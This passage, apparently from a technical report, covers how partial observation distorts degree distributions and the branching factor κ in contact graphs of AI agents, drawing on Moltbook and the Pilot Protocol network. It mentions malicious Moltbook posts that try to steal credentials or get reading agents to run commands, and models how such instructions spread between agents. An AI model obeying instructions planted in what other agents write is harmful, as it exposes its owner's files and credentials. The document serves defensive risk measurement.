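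For a contact graph, whether a language model reads the incoming text matters more than whether a person prompts the agent. An agent prompted by hand still reads what other agents wrote and may act on it. A script that posts fixed text can expose others to an instruction but can't pass on one it receives. Such scripts were easy to run on Moltbook. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people could get around the test meant to keep them out, and that spam campaigns peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. It is reasonable to treat accounts that post almost only duplicates as sources only, by removing the links through which they appear to receive text. This would remove many of the largest out-degrees.

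### Since Meta bought Moltbook

Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed price in March 2026 and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *meta acquires motlbook social network for agents* (2026). Meta was interested in the platform as a way to connect agents through what its spokesperson called an "always-on directory" (The Next Web, *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*). Within days, Digital Today reported new terms of service that make users fully responsible for what their agents do. Users still needed an X account to sign up, according to *meta updates moltbook terms to make users liable for ai agent actions*.

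It is unclear what access researchers have had since then. 10a Labs considered its data collection consistent with the terms in force on 23 February, but that judgement doesn't cover the new terms, so anyone planning a new crawl should check the current ones first. The longest of the six datasets, published by Zerhoudi and colleagues, ends on 9 March. The graphs therefore describe Moltbook before the sale.

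### The Pilot Protocol network

The Pilot Protocol is a network that lets agents send each other encrypted messages. Each agent gets an address, and two agents can communicate only after both have accepted a handshake. The network's registry stores each accepted handshake as a trust link. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed a snapshot of the registry from 11 February 2026.

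The snapshot has 626 agents, most of them running OpenClaw, and 1,968 links, of which 401 connect an agent to itself. Without these self-links, 1,567 links remain, the mean degree is 5.0, and 66 agents have no links. The largest connected group has 412 agents, about two thirds of the total.

The best-connected agent has a degree of 39 in the registry's count, which includes self-links. The registry's mean degree of 6.29 is correct only if each self-link counts twice, so the maximum without self-links could be 37.

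Since the messages are encrypted, Calin could not tell whether two linked agents had exchanged thousands of messages or none. The graph shows which contacts were possible, and a κ calculated from the published totals would describe permissions rather than traffic. The Moltbook graphs, by contrast, show contacts that took place but leave out most of the possible ones.

### Did the agents join by themselves?

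Calin says that most of the agents discovered the network, installed its software and chose their contacts without human direction, but the paper's evidence doesn't establish this. If it's true, contact graphs can grow without anyone deciding that they should.

The main problem is that the snapshot has no record of how any agent joined, such as installation logs, instructions or registration times. Calin acknowledges that people set up a minority of the agents by hand for testing or research, and that the data can't distinguish these from the rest. The data therefore can't show that they were a minority. Calin's company, Vulture Labs, develops and operates the network, so it benefits if agents seem to choose its product. It is also in the best position to publish stronger evidence.

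Many links join agents with adjacent or nearly adjacent addresses, which the registry assigns in order of registration. Calin compares this to people befriending their neighbours. It would also happen if one operator started a batch of agents and connected them to each other. Three of the ten best-connected agents, including the one with 39 links, have consecutive addresses (ending in 03E7, 03E8 and 03E9). If the ten were scattered at random over 626 addresses, the chance of three in a row would be about 0.2%. Agents that joined in the same busy hour might also show this pattern, so it doesn't prove a common operator.

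The self-links suggest the same thing. An agent gains nothing by trusting its own address, yet 64% of the agents did so. Calin suggests, as one possible explanation, that setup scripts made each agent trust a list of peers that included itself. Such scripts could also explain the links between neighbours, in which case the graph would partly be a copy of somebody's list. All 626 agents were also online at the time of the snapshot. That is easier to explain if they ran on rented servers than if they ran on many people's own computers, unless the registry removes offline agents.

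Some agents may well have joined unprompted, since OpenClaw agents can find and install software. But batches of agents that people set up with scripts would explain the published data at least as well. To decide between these explanations, Vulture Labs would need to release registration times, some indication of who operates each agent, and the instructions a sample of agents had when they installed the software.

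### How far this applies to agents at work

Neither platform is a good model of agents inside an organisation. Moltbook accounts comment because of a suggestion in a file, and usually nothing depends on the reply. Moltbook has hubs in large part because its public feed is ranked and some accounts comment in bulk. By contrast, the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly ran agents in structured workflows, where designers had decided many of the contacts in advance. The mean degree of 9 to 12 found on Moltbook is therefore a poor estimate for a company's agents, and the maximum of 16,879 is a worse one. The Pilot network is smaller, and an unknown part of it may be a test.

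Moltbook is more informative about contact between agents whose owners don't know each other. Fortune notes that OpenClaw runs on its user's own hardware and can reach the files there, so an agent that reads Moltbook may also handle its owner's work. 10a Labs classed 3,378 of 228,684 posts, about 1.5%, as malicious, including attempts to steal credentials and to get agents to run commands. An agent that visits the platform and has access to a company's documents links the platform's contact graph to the company's. The company can count such agents from its gateway logs, and that count is probably more useful for its security than anything in the public graphs.

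Public platforms also over-represent contact that takes place in public. Agentverse, a commercial platform for hosting agents, has a public directory of more than 36,000 of them. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) tested the platform's interface and found that a caller has to authenticate as an agent to use its mailbox, so outsiders can't see which agents write to each other.

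## Work out how partial observation distorts degrees

Every source described so far records only some of the agents or some of their contacts. How far this distorts the degrees depends on how the rest went missing. An analyst can calculate the error for an invented population whose true degrees are known. In the one used here, 90% of agents have degree 2 and 10% are hubs with degree 50:

⟨k⟩ = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8

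κ = (0.9 × 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 × 49) / 6.8 ≈ 36.3

The links are random apart from these degrees, so an error keeps spreading if each contact passes it on with probability above 1/κ, about 2.8%.

### Record each link with probability q

Suppose a log records each link with probability q, independently of the others. An agent with i contacts then appears to have k of them with a binomial probability, and averaging over all agents gives the distribution in the log:

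p̃_k = Σ p_i C(i, k) q^k (1 − q)^(i−k), summed over all i ≥ k

C(i, k) is the number of ways to choose k contacts out of i. *Estimation of global network statistics from incomplete data* (Bliss, Danforth and Dodds, 2014) gives this thinning formula for networks in which all of the nodes are visible but only some of the links are.

At q = 0.2, an agent with two contacts has a 64% chance of appearing in the data with no contacts, a 32% chance of appearing with one and a 4% chance of appearing with both. Agents with two contacts make up 90% of the population, so about 58% of all agents have two contacts but appear isolated. A hub with 50 contacts appears with about 10.

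The mean degree falls to q⟨k⟩, or 1.36. The average of k(k − 1) counts pairs of contacts, and both contacts in a pair have to be recorded, so it is multiplied by q². κ is the second average divided by the first, so it is multiplied by q and falls to about 7.3. If each contact passes on an error 5% of the time, each affected agent passes it to 1.8 others on average, and the error spreads. Someone judging the risk from the recorded κ would calculate 0.36 and wrongly expect the error to die out.

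Many datasets leave out agents with no recorded contacts, as most of the Moltbook graphs do. In the example, this raises the mean degree from 1.36 to 3.2 and makes hubs appear to make up 24% of the population. Dividing 3.2 by q would give 16, more than twice the true mean. κ stays at 7.3 because isolated agents don't affect it.

Dividing each agent's recorded degree by q doesn't restore the distribution either. If q is 0.2, agents with a true degree of 2 would get an estimate of 0, 5 or 10. *Provable and Practical Approximations for the Degree Distribution using Sublinear Graph Samples* (Eden, Jain and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on real networks in which existing sampling methods missed either the low or the high end of the distribution. Better corrections adjust the distribution as a whole rather than each agent's degree separately.

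Dividing the largest recorded degree by q gives a close estimate of the true maximum if one hub is far larger than the rest, but it can overestimate the maximum if many hubs have similar degrees. With a million agents, the example has 100,000 equal hubs, and the highest recorded degree among them would be about 24 by chance. Dividing by 0.2 gives 120, although no agent has more than 50 contacts. Bliss and colleagues use a different formula for the maximum when many nodes have similarly high degrees.

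An archive may also lose individual messages rather than whole links. Bliss and colleagues studied replies on Twitter using between 25% and 55% of all tweets. If each message survives with probability q, a link that carried w messages is visible with probability

1 − (1 − q)^w

The main dataset of *The Moltbook Illusion* contains 11.6% of comments. If these were a random sample, the dataset would include 12% of the links that carried one comment and 71% of those that carried ten. An archive therefore usually captures a larger share of links than of messages, and the links it misses are mostly ones that agents rarely used.

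### Keep a random share of agents

A study may instead cover a random 20% of agents and only the contacts among them. Each contact of a covered agent is visible only if the other agent is also covered, which has a probability of 0.2. The thinning formula therefore gives the same mean of 1.36 and κ of 7.3 as before. However, only 4% of links remain instead of 20%, because both agents have to be covered.

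A real protein interaction network follows the same pattern. Its best-connected protein has 283 partners. *The effects of incomplete protein interaction data on structural and evolutionary inferences* kept random shares of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the proteins, and peaks appeared in the tail of the degree distribution at about 226, 170, 113 and 57 partners.

In *Compensating for population sampling in simulations of epidemic spread*, Génois, Vestergaard and colleagues (2015) removed people at random from wearable-sensor records collected at a workplace, a high school and a conference, then simulated epidemics among those who remained. Large outbreaks became rarer as they removed more people, and eventually stopped happening. A missing person can neither catch nor pass on the disease, so the simulation in effect treats everyone outside the study as vaccinated. A simulation on one company's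 part of a contact graph has the same flaw.

Génois and colleagues found that this kind of sampling leaves density, the share of possible links that exist, unchanged on average, both overall and between any two departments or school classes. Someone with a random sample of agents can therefore report densities without correcting them.

### Power laws that disappear or appear

In many networks, the share of nodes with degree k seems to be proportional to k^(−γ) for some constant γ. This relationship is a power law, and researchers call such networks scale-free. A small γ means a heavy tail with very large hubs, so people often fit a power law to decide whether hubs matter.

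Stumpf, Wiuf and May (2005), in *Subnets of scale-free networks are not scale-free*, showed that a power-law degree distribution changes form when an analyst samples nodes at random, because most nodes have few links and easily lose them all. The Poisson distribution, which arises when every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, keeps its form under this sampling, as does the exponential.

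For example, in a network whose degrees follow a power law with γ = 2, 61% of nodes have one link. If we keep 20% of the nodes, about 65% of the kept nodes appear isolated, and 71% of the other kept nodes appear to have one link. At high degrees, however, the distribution still falls with the original γ. This is why *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) fits power laws only above a minimum degree.

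The distortion depends on how much of the network is missing. In *Statistical properties of sampled networks*, Lee, Kim and Jeong sampled one artificial and three real networks. The samples' degree distributions still looked roughly like power laws, but the fitted exponent γ rose as the share of nodes or links sampled fell. An analyst who ignored this would conclude that large hubs are rarer than they are.

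Partial recording can also make a random network look as if its degrees follow a power law. If agents each have about 15 contacts at random, the degree distribution peaks at around 15. Recording 10% of the links lowers the mean to 1.5, and once agents with no recorded links are dropped, the distribution falls steadily from 1. According to *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction networks from experimentally measured sub-networks*, the peak disappears when the mean recorded degree drops below 2. The paper argues that most measured protein networks are above this level, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain their shape. Bliss and colleagues add that degrees span several orders of magnitude in real scale-free networks but not in thinned random ones. A steady decline over degrees 1 to 8 is therefore very weak evidence of a power law.

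### Record every contact of sampled agents

The best case is a random sample of agents with complete logs, including contacts with agents outside the sample. Each sampled agent's degree is then correct, and the estimates of ⟨k⟩ and κ are off only by sampling error. Zhang, Kolaczyk and Spencer (2015), in *Estimating Network Degree Distributions Under Sampling*, point out that the number of sampled agents at each degree only has to be divided by the fraction of agents sampled to estimate the number in the whole network.

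A small sample can still miss the tail of the degree distribution by chance. A sample of 20 agents from the example has a 12% chance of including no hub, in which case κ appears to be 1. If hubs are rarer, say one agent in 10,000, an analyst needs to sample about 30,000 agents for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Such a sample also gives wrong results if the analysis counts agents outside it. This is an easy mistake to make, because the logs name the sampled agents' counterparts and a graph-drawing program will include those as nodes too. But the logs contain only the counterparts' contacts with the sample, so their degrees come out too low. In the example with a 20% sample, counting every agent named in the logs gives a mean degree of 4.5 and a κ of 23.4, while counting only the sampled agents gives the correct values.

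Collecting complete logs for the counterparts causes the opposite error, because hubs have more chances to be somebody's counterpart. Zhang, Kolaczyk and Spencer show that an agent of degree k enters this enlarged sample with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(k+1), where p is the share of agents in the original sample. In the example, the measured mean degree is 10.9 when p = 20%. It rises to 30.8 when p = 1%, because low-degree agents are then much less likely than hubs to be included.

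### Follow links from a starting point

Investigations of incidents often go further, starting with an affected agent, examining its contacts, and then examining theirs. Like a spreading error, they reach agents in proportion to their degree, so the share with degree k among agents reached by following a random link is

q_k = k p_k / ⟨k⟩

This is the size-biased rule. (Here q_k is a share of agents, unlike the recording probability q.) Hubs in the example are 10% of agents but account for 0.1 × 50 / 6.8 = 73.5% of link ends. The mean degree of agents reached this way is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = κ + 1, or about 37.3. This is a poor estimate of a typical agent's degree, but subtracting 1 gives κ. An analyst who calculates κ as if these agents were a random sample gets 48.3 instead of about 36.3.

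*Towards Unbiased BFS Sampling* (Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran, 2011) reports a large bias of this kind on Facebook. A crawler that visited a user's friends, then their friends, and so on, found a mean degree of 324, when the true mean was 94.

The researchers also worked out how the bias falls as the crawl covers more of the network. In a random graph, the chance that a crawl has not yet found a node with k links is t^k, where t falls from 1 to 0 as the crawl proceeds. The crawl therefore finds hubs early and low-degree nodes late. For the example population, the mean degree of the agents found so far is about 37 in a very small crawl, 25 once the crawl has covered 20% of agents, 11.6 at 50%, and 6.8 at the end. The order in which the crawler visits new nodes does not affect these results.

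Kurant (2010), in *On the bias of BFS*, found in simulations that the bias also grows when well-connected nodes tend to link to each other. Lee and colleagues found that a crawl lowers the fitted γ, because it reaches the hubs early and records all their links. Random sampling of nodes or links raised γ, so two studies of the same network could report different tails for its degree distribution just because they sampled it differently.

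Lee and colleagues also found that crawls made busy nodes seem to link to quiet ones more than they did. This bias probably doesn't explain the negative assortativity on Moltbook, since crawlers there mostly requested lists of posts instead of following replies from one account to the next.

### How traceroute created a power law

The best-known case of a sampling method producing a false tail comes from maps of the internet. Traceroute is a program that lists the routers on the path from one computer to another. In 1999, Faloutsos, Faloutsos and Faloutsos used a map built from such paths and reported that routers' degrees followed a power law. Mapping projects typically traced paths from a few sources to many destinations, because each source needed its own equipment.

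In *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements* (2002), Lakhina, Byers and colleagues tested this method on artificial networks. They built a random graph of 100,000 nodes with a mean degree of 15 and no large hubs, then combined the shortest paths from one source to 1,000 destinations. The degrees on the resulting map closely resembled a power law. The tail remained long when they used five or ten sources.

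The map distorted the degrees because it was missing links. It included nearly all the links of a few nodes but only a small fraction of the links of most. The researchers also considered whether shortest paths favour well-connected nodes, but the nodes on the map had much the same true degrees as those left off it. When they repeated the experiment on a network that had a power law, the map again showed one, so a power law on the map is compatible with networks that have one and networks that don't.

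Clauset and Moore explained the pattern mathematically in *Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions*. Suppose a map grows outward from one source through a random graph with mean degree c, adding a link only when it leads to a new node. After the process has handled a share t of the nodes, a share e^(−ct) remains undiscovered, so the next node leads to m = c e^(−ct) new nodes on average. Because m shrinks exponentially, it takes as long to fall from 100 to 10 as from 10 to 1. Averaged over the whole process, the share of nodes with observed degree k is proportional to 1/k, for k up to about c.

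Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues then proved in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* that the same thing happens even if every node has the same degree. If every node has 10 links, their formula implies that 71% of nodes appear to have one link, 9% appear to have two, and only 1.4% appear to have all ten. The distribution looks heavy-tailed, but κ comes out at 3.1 instead of 9. Someone using this map would expect dangerous hubs because of the apparent tail, but would underestimate the risk if they relied on κ.

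The internet's degrees may still follow a power law. Clauset and Moore note that the distortion produces an exponent γ of 1, whereas the published value for routers was about 2.5. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) reports that some researchers think using enough sources reduces the bias sufficiently to tell scale-free networks from more uniform ones. But Achlioptas and colleagues cite simulations in which the number of sources needed grew in proportion to the mean degree.

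A company could make the same mistake with its agents. Suppose it plants a harmless marker in one agent's output and records only how each other agent first receives it. The resulting map from that single source leaves out every link that brought the marker to an agent that already had it. Recording every arrival would recover many of these links with little extra effort.

### Sample by activity

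Random samples of calls or messages, such as Anthropic's sample of tool calls, over-represent active agents. If agents of degree k have average activity a_k, their share of the sample is proportional to a_k p_k. When activity is proportional to degree, this reduces to the size-biased rule.

The direction of the error depends on which agents make more calls. If hubs in the example make five times as many calls as other agents, they account for 36% of sampled calls, and the mean degree across those calls is 19. If low-degree agents make ten times as many calls as hubs, perhaps because they are coding agents editing private files, hubs account for 1% of sampled calls and the mean is 2.5. A provider could find out which error applies to its sample by counting the calls and contacts of a few hundred randomly chosen agents.

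### Observe for a short time

A short window misses links that agents didn't happen to use while it was open. If messages on a link arrive at random times at an average rate r, a window of length t includes at least one with probability

1 − e^(−rt)

If the agents in the example use each link once every 4.5 days on average, a one-day window catches 20% of links and κ appears to be 7.3. A one-week window catches 79%, which raises the apparent κ to 28.6.

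Real messages come in bursts, so an observation window usually captures fewer links than this formula predicts. Agents also use some links more often than others, and a hub can't show more contacts in a day than the messages it exchanged, so a hub with 50 contacts and ten messages a day will show at most ten contacts in a day of data.

The timing of the observation window also matters. Krings and colleagues found that phone networks built from weekend calls differed from those built from weekday calls, and that networks from holiday periods differed too. In an agent network, the week that includes the end of the month may show contacts between accounting agents that are absent from the other three weeks of the month.

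### Add false links to missing ones

Methods that infer contacts, such as matching text between accounts, can create false links and miss real ones. *Estimation of the Epidemic Branching Factor in Noisy Contact Networks* (Li, Sussman and Kolaczyk, 2020) shows that even if an analyst tunes such a method until the total number of links looks right, the estimate of κ can still be far too low.

Suppose the method misses 20% of links in the example and adds the same number of false ones between random agents. The mean degree is still 6.8, but κ falls from 36.3 to 25.7 because most of the missing links belonged to hubs, while most of the false ones go to low-degree agents, which are more numerous. For networks with very heavy tails, the result of Li, Sussman and Kolaczyk implies that the same errors would reduce κ by about 36%.

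They also show that in large networks this bias is much bigger than the random variation between noisy measurements. So repeating the measurement and getting almost the same κ is not evidence that κ is right.

### Contacts rarely go missing at random

Most of the formulas above assume that every contact is equally likely to be recorded. That assumption is unlikely to hold for agents, because agents at the same company often share a provider and probably work mostly with each other. A single provider or employer may therefore see far more of its own agents' contacts than it would if agents mixed at random.

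Suppose a provider serves 20% of agents, and 60% of their contacts are with other agents on the same provider because those contacts are in-house. If the provider counts only contacts where it serves both agents, it will find an average of 0.6 × 6.8 = 4.08 contacts per agent. An analyst who assumes random mixing will divide this by 0.2 and get 20.4, three times the true mean of 6.8.

κ has the same problem. If each contact has an independent 60% chance of being in-house, the provider's records give a κ of 21.8, and dividing by 0.2 turns this into 109. The uncorrected figure was 40% too low, but the corrected one is three times too high. The right divisor is the share of contacts recorded, which the provider can't learn from its market share.

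In the workplace and school data, Génois and colleagues found that links within groups had more contact on average than links between them, and that the number of contacts per link varied more widely. If agents behave similarly, a short window or an incomplete archive will also over-represent in-house links.

A link's chance of being recorded can also depend on the degree of the nodes it connects. *Are scale-free networks robust to measurement errors?* (2005) compared sources of data on yeast proteins. One source missed links at roughly the same rate for all proteins. Another missed fewer links overall, but those it missed tended to belong to proteins with more partners. The more complete source could therefore be worse for studying hubs.

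Collection limits have this effect on agents. If a log keeps at most ten contacts per agent, the hubs in the example have 10 recorded contacts and every other agent has 2. The mean is then 2.8, so the log contains 41% of the contacts. Random thinning to 41% would give a κ of about 15, but the cap gives 3.9. Moltbook's limit of 1,000 comments per post and the limit of ten reads per chunk in the METR and Redwood Research investigation are both caps of this kind.

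Stumpf and colleagues warn that even networks that keep their shape under random sampling can lose it under non-random sampling, so it is worth finding out why contacts are missing before choosing a formula to correct for them.

### The direction of each error

The figures in brackets are for the example population, with true values of 6.8 for ⟨k⟩ and 36.3 for κ.

| Mechanism | ⟨k⟩ | κ | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
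| Random 20% of links, or of agents and the links among them | Too low (1.4) | Too low (7.3) | Hubs shrink; a power law looks steeper |
| The same, without isolated agents | Too low (3.2) | Too low (7.3) | Hubs shrink but look more common |
| All contacts of randomly sampled agents | Right on average | Right in large samples | Small samples miss rare hubs |
| Following links, small crawl | Too high (37.3) | Too high (48.3) | Too heavy; a power law looks flatter |
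| First paths from one source | Too low (about 2) | Too low if all degrees are equal, otherwise uncertain | Can look like a power law when there is none |
| Sampling by activity | Too high if busy agents have more contacts, too low if they have fewer | Same direction as ⟨k⟩ | Too heavy or too light, in the same direction |
| Short time window | Too low | Too low | Rarely used links missing |
| 20% of links missing, replaced by false ones | Right (6.8) | Too low (25.7) | Too light |
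| At most ten contacts kept per agent | Too low (2.8) | Too low (3.9) | Cut off at 10 |
| 60% of contacts in-house, divided by a 20% market share | Too high (20.4) | Too high (109) | Stretched threefold |

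## Recover the degree distribution from a sample

An analyst who knows how contacts went missing can sometimes estimate the true degrees from the recorded ones. Recovering the whole distribution takes a lot of data and some assumptions about its shape, but recovering κ often takes only one division.

### Write the sampling as a matrix

Zhang, Kolaczyk and Spencer treat the task as an inverse problem, meaning one that infers causes from their effects. Let N_i be the true number of agents with degree i, and Ñ_k the number that appear in the data with degree k. On average,

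E[Ñ_k] = Σ P_ki N_i, summed over all i

where P_ki is the probability that an agent of degree i enters the data and appears there with degree k. These probabilities form the sampling matrix P. It depends only on how the analyst collected the data, so anyone who knows the sampling design can write it down without knowing the network.

For thinning with every agent visible, P_ki = C(i, k) q^k (1 − q)^(i−k). If the data cover a random share q of agents and the links among them, each entry has one more factor of q, because the agent itself must be in the sample. With q = 0.2 and no degree above 2, the matrix for thinning is:

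| | True degree 0 | True degree 1 | True degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded degree 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Recorded degree 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Recorded degree 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Bliss and colleagues derive the exact inverse for thinning:

N_k = Σ (−1)^(i−k) C(i, k) (1 − q)^(i−k) q^(−i) E[Ñ_i], summed over all i ≥ k

Suppose 1,000 agents each have two contacts. On average, 640 will have no recorded contacts, 320 will have one and 40 will have two, and from these counts the formula correctly gives 1,000 agents with two contacts. But if chance produces 50 agents with two recorded contacts and 310 with one, the formula gives 1,250 agents with two contacts, −450 with one and 200 with none.

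The problem gets much worse at higher degrees. At q = 0.2, every weight applied to the number of agents recorded with ten contacts has a factor of 5^10 (about 9.8 million), and the weights alternate in sign. One extra agent recorded with ten contacts raises the estimated number with six contacts by 840 million and lowers the estimated number with five by 806 million.

Zhang and colleagues show that the matrix's condition number, which measures how much inversion can magnify errors, is q^(−K) when the largest true degree in the node sample is K. For K = 50 and q = 0.2, that is about 10^35. When they sampled 60% of the nodes in a random graph of 100 nodes and 500 links, the estimate they got by inverting the matrix still swung back and forth from one degree to the next.

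### Look for a smooth solution

Zhang and colleagues therefore search for counts that fit the data fairly well and also change smoothly with degree. Their estimator minimises

Σ (Ñ_k − Σ P_ki N_i)² / v_k + λ Σ (N_(i+1) − 2N_i + N_(i−1))²

subject to two constraints. No count may be negative, and the counts must add up to the known number of agents. The first term penalises a poor fit, with v_k as the approximate variance of each recorded count. The second penalises jagged solutions, and λ sets how much smoothness matters. To choose λ, the researchers add small random disturbances to the data, solve the problem again, and use the changes to estimate the prediction error.

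The tests of the estimator used sampling rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on simulated networks, which were random graphs with one or two blocks and no large hubs. The error measure, D, is the largest gap between the true and estimated cumulative distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. When the sample consisted of random nodes and the links among them, the estimator did much better than either the raw sample or ordinary smoothing. When the sampled nodes had complete records, the raw sample was already competitive.

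The researchers then took 30% samples of nine groups of communities from the social networks Friendster, Orkut and LiveJournal, where the largest degrees ranged from 357 to 1,779. The median D was between 0.27 and 0.48 in the raw samples and between 0.01 and 0.06 after correction.

These results are good for the bulk of the distribution, but D barely changes when an estimate misses the hubs. In the earlier population, 99% of agents have 5 contacts and 1% have 505. An estimate that omitted every hub would have a D of only 0.01, as good as the best result on Orkut, but would give a κ of 4 instead of 256.5.

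Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observed Sparse Graphs*, tested an adapted version on 10% samples of seven real networks. They estimated the counts at only 40 degrees, spaced more widely at the high end, because smoothing over every whole number tended to flatten a heavy tail into a ramp. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true distributions on a logarithmic scale. With a known sampling rate, the median error was 0.24, compared with 0.63 for the raw sample and 1.18 for dividing each recorded degree by the rate. But on two internet routing networks with especially heavy tails, the raw sample had a lower error (0.30 on both) than the corrected estimate (0.37 and 0.39).

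The smoothness assumption may also be wrong for agents. A product that limits each session to 25 subagents could produce a spike at degree 25, which the estimator would spread over neighbouring degrees. The estimator is reasonable for describing typical agents from a fairly large sample, but risky for estimating the tail.

### Correct κ directly

Questions about spread often don't need the whole distribution. Under thinning, an agent with k contacts has qk recorded contacts on average. It also has k(k − 1) ordered pairs of contacts, and both members of a pair survive with probability q². Averaging over all agents gives

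recorded κ = q²⟨k(k − 1)⟩ / (q⟨k⟩) = qκ

so dividing the recorded κ by q recovers the true one. In the two-type population from the previous section, 7.26 / 0.2 = 36.3. The calculation doesn't require the number of agents or the shape of the distribution, and it also works for a random share of agents with the links among them.

Dividing every degree by q before calculating κ makes the result too high by (1 − q)/q, or 4 when q is 0.2. That error would be modest in the example but would double κ in a population where everyone has five contacts.

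A similar correction helps when agents can be reinfected after someone cleans them. Zhang and colleagues use an upper bound of 1/√⟨k²⟩ on the threshold for such a process, expressed as the ratio of the rate of spread to the rate of cleaning. An analyst can estimate ⟨k²⟩ by dividing the recorded average of k(k − 1) by q² and adding the recorded mean degree divided by q. For the example population, this gives a threshold of at most 6.3%.

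### Estimate an unknown recording rate

Any error in q directly causes an error in the corrected κ. If the true q is 0.2 and the analyst assumes 0.1, the corrected κ is 72.6 instead of 36.3.

One tempting estimate of q is the number of agents in the sample divided by the number in the population. If the sample is a list of contacts, however, this is too low, because sampled agents whose contacts are all missing don't appear on the list. Xu and colleagues correct for this with a formula from a mathematical model of sparse networks:

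q ≈ (n_s / n)^(1/(1+σ))

Here n is the number of agents with at least one contact, n_s is the number that still have at least one in the sample, and σ describes the tail of the distribution. A simple estimate of σ is the share of those n_s agents that have exactly one recorded contact.

In a 20% sample of the example population, about 8.5% of all agents would appear with at least one contact, and 68% of those would have exactly one. The formula gives a q of 0.23, and so a κ of about 31.6. Using 0.085 for q instead would give a κ of about 86.

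Xu and colleagues estimated the number of links in 13 real networks, each at three sampling rates. The median error was 7.1% when they knew the rate, 21.7% with the simple estimate of σ, and 260% with the uncorrected share. Recording the sampling rate during collection therefore reduces the error more than estimating it later. The method also requires the number of agents that have contacts, which can be far below the number of registered accounts, as it was on Moltbook.

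All these estimates assume random sampling. When Xu and colleagues instead followed links outwards from a starting point on six of the networks, the median error rose to 588%, even though they knew what share of nodes they had reached. Dividing by q is also unsafe when a company sees mostly its own agents' contacts. In the previous section's example of this, the estimate of κ was three times too high.

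### Remove the effect of false links

Suppose a text-matching method misses a share β of true links and adds an average of f false ones per agent, at random. The recorded averages are then

recorded ⟨k⟩ = (1 − β)⟨k⟩ + f

recorded ⟨k(k − 1)⟩ = (1 − β)²⟨k(k − 1)⟩ + 2(1 − β) f ⟨k⟩ + f²

An analyst who knows β and f can solve these equations for the true averages. In the earlier example, where β is 20% and f is 1.36, the correction raises κ from 25.7 back to 36.3. A provider could estimate β with the test messages suggested earlier, and f by running its matching method on accounts that can't have had contact.

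Without such tests, one noisy record is generally not enough to separate the two kinds of error. Li, Sussman and Kolaczyk show that three records of the same network are enough if their errors are independent. Their estimator counts the links in one record, the pairs of nodes whose link status differs between two records, and the pairs linked in exactly one of the three. These counts give three equations for the density of true links, the rate of false links and the rate of missed links.

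The estimator was accurate in simulations, even for networks of modest size, and the researchers applied it to contact data from British schools and a French hospital. The independence condition could be hard to meet for agents. Running the same matching program three times on the same logs would repeat its mistakes, and logs from three different days would contain different contacts.

### Show how much depends on a few hubs

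No correction can restore a hub that isn't in the sample. Suppose one agent has 2,000 contacts and 10,000 others have five each, so the true κ is 80.7. A random 20% sample of agents misses the hub four times out of five, and the corrected κ is then about 3.8. When the sample includes the hub, the corrected κ is about 298. Both estimates are far from the true value, even though each sample covers 2,000 agents.

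Resampling the data to get a confidence interval (the bootstrap) doesn't solve this. If the hub is absent from the sample, it is absent from every resample too, so the interval will be narrow and wrong. A more informative report would include three figures:

- κ as estimated
- κ without the best-connected agent
- the highest κ that hubs too rare to appear in the sample could produce

For the last of these, suppose an analyst has complete logs for 1,000 randomly chosen agents, and all have five contacts. The estimated κ is 4. With 95% confidence, hubs make up less than about 0.3% of the population, because a larger share would probably have put at least one in the sample. But if 0.3% of agents had 500 contacts each, κ would be about 118. The sample therefore supports a range of 4 to about 118, where the upper figure assumes that no agent has more than 500 contacts.

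If the log instead records a random 20% of each agent's links, the hub in the first example appears with about 400 contacts. Dividing by 0.2 gives an estimate of 2,000, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 175. Sampling links does much less harm here than leaving out agents.

### Weight agents by their chance of inclusion

When some agents are more likely than others to enter a sample, an analyst can use Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which weights each sampled agent by 1 divided by its probability of inclusion. This requires complete logs for the sampled agents, or at least good estimates of their degrees.

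Suppose a company examines a random 1% of agents and then all of their contacts. In the two-type population, an agent with two contacts has a 3% chance of inclusion and a hub has a 40% chance. Weighting them by about 34 and 2.5 lowers the estimated mean degree from 30.8 to the correct 6.8. For a sample of tool calls, the weight is 1 divided by the agent's number of calls, if the analyst can find that number.

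Weighting is harder when the data consist of random links, because an agent's chance of appearing depends on its unknown true degree. Bliss and colleagues estimate the degree first and then use it to calculate the weight. Their estimated distributions were statistically indistinguishable from the true ones for most test networks when the data covered at least 30% of nodes, or 30% of links with all nodes visible. When only the nodes on sampled links were visible, the method needed more than 50% of links. For a simulated network with a heavy tail, the statistical test found a difference at every sampling rate below 100%, though it can detect trivial differences in networks that large.

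In a random sample of messages, each link should be weighted by the inverse of its chance of appearing, which the earlier formula gives as 1 − (1 − q)^w. Bliss and colleagues estimate w, the number of messages on the link, by dividing the recorded number by q. This can make the weight far too low for links that agents used only once. At the 11.6% coverage of *The Moltbook Illusion*, a link with one recorded comment would have an estimated w of 8.6 and a weight of 1.5. If the link really carried only one comment, its weight should be 8.6.

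### Estimate the degree of one agent

Sometimes the question is how many contacts a particular agent has, for instance when deciding which agents to inspect first. The simplest answer is its recorded degree divided by q. Ganguly and Kolaczyk (2017), in *Estimation of Vertex Degrees in a Sampled Network*, compared this with several alternatives, including a Bayesian estimate that also uses the degree distribution:

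estimated degree = Σ i C(i, k) (1 − q)^i p_i / Σ C(i, k) (1 − q)^i p_i, summed over all i ≥ k

Suppose an agent in the two-type population has two recorded contacts and q is 0.2. Dividing 2 by 0.2 gives 10, a degree that no agent has. The Bayesian estimate is 2.1, because the agent is almost certainly an ordinary one whose two contacts both happened to be recorded.

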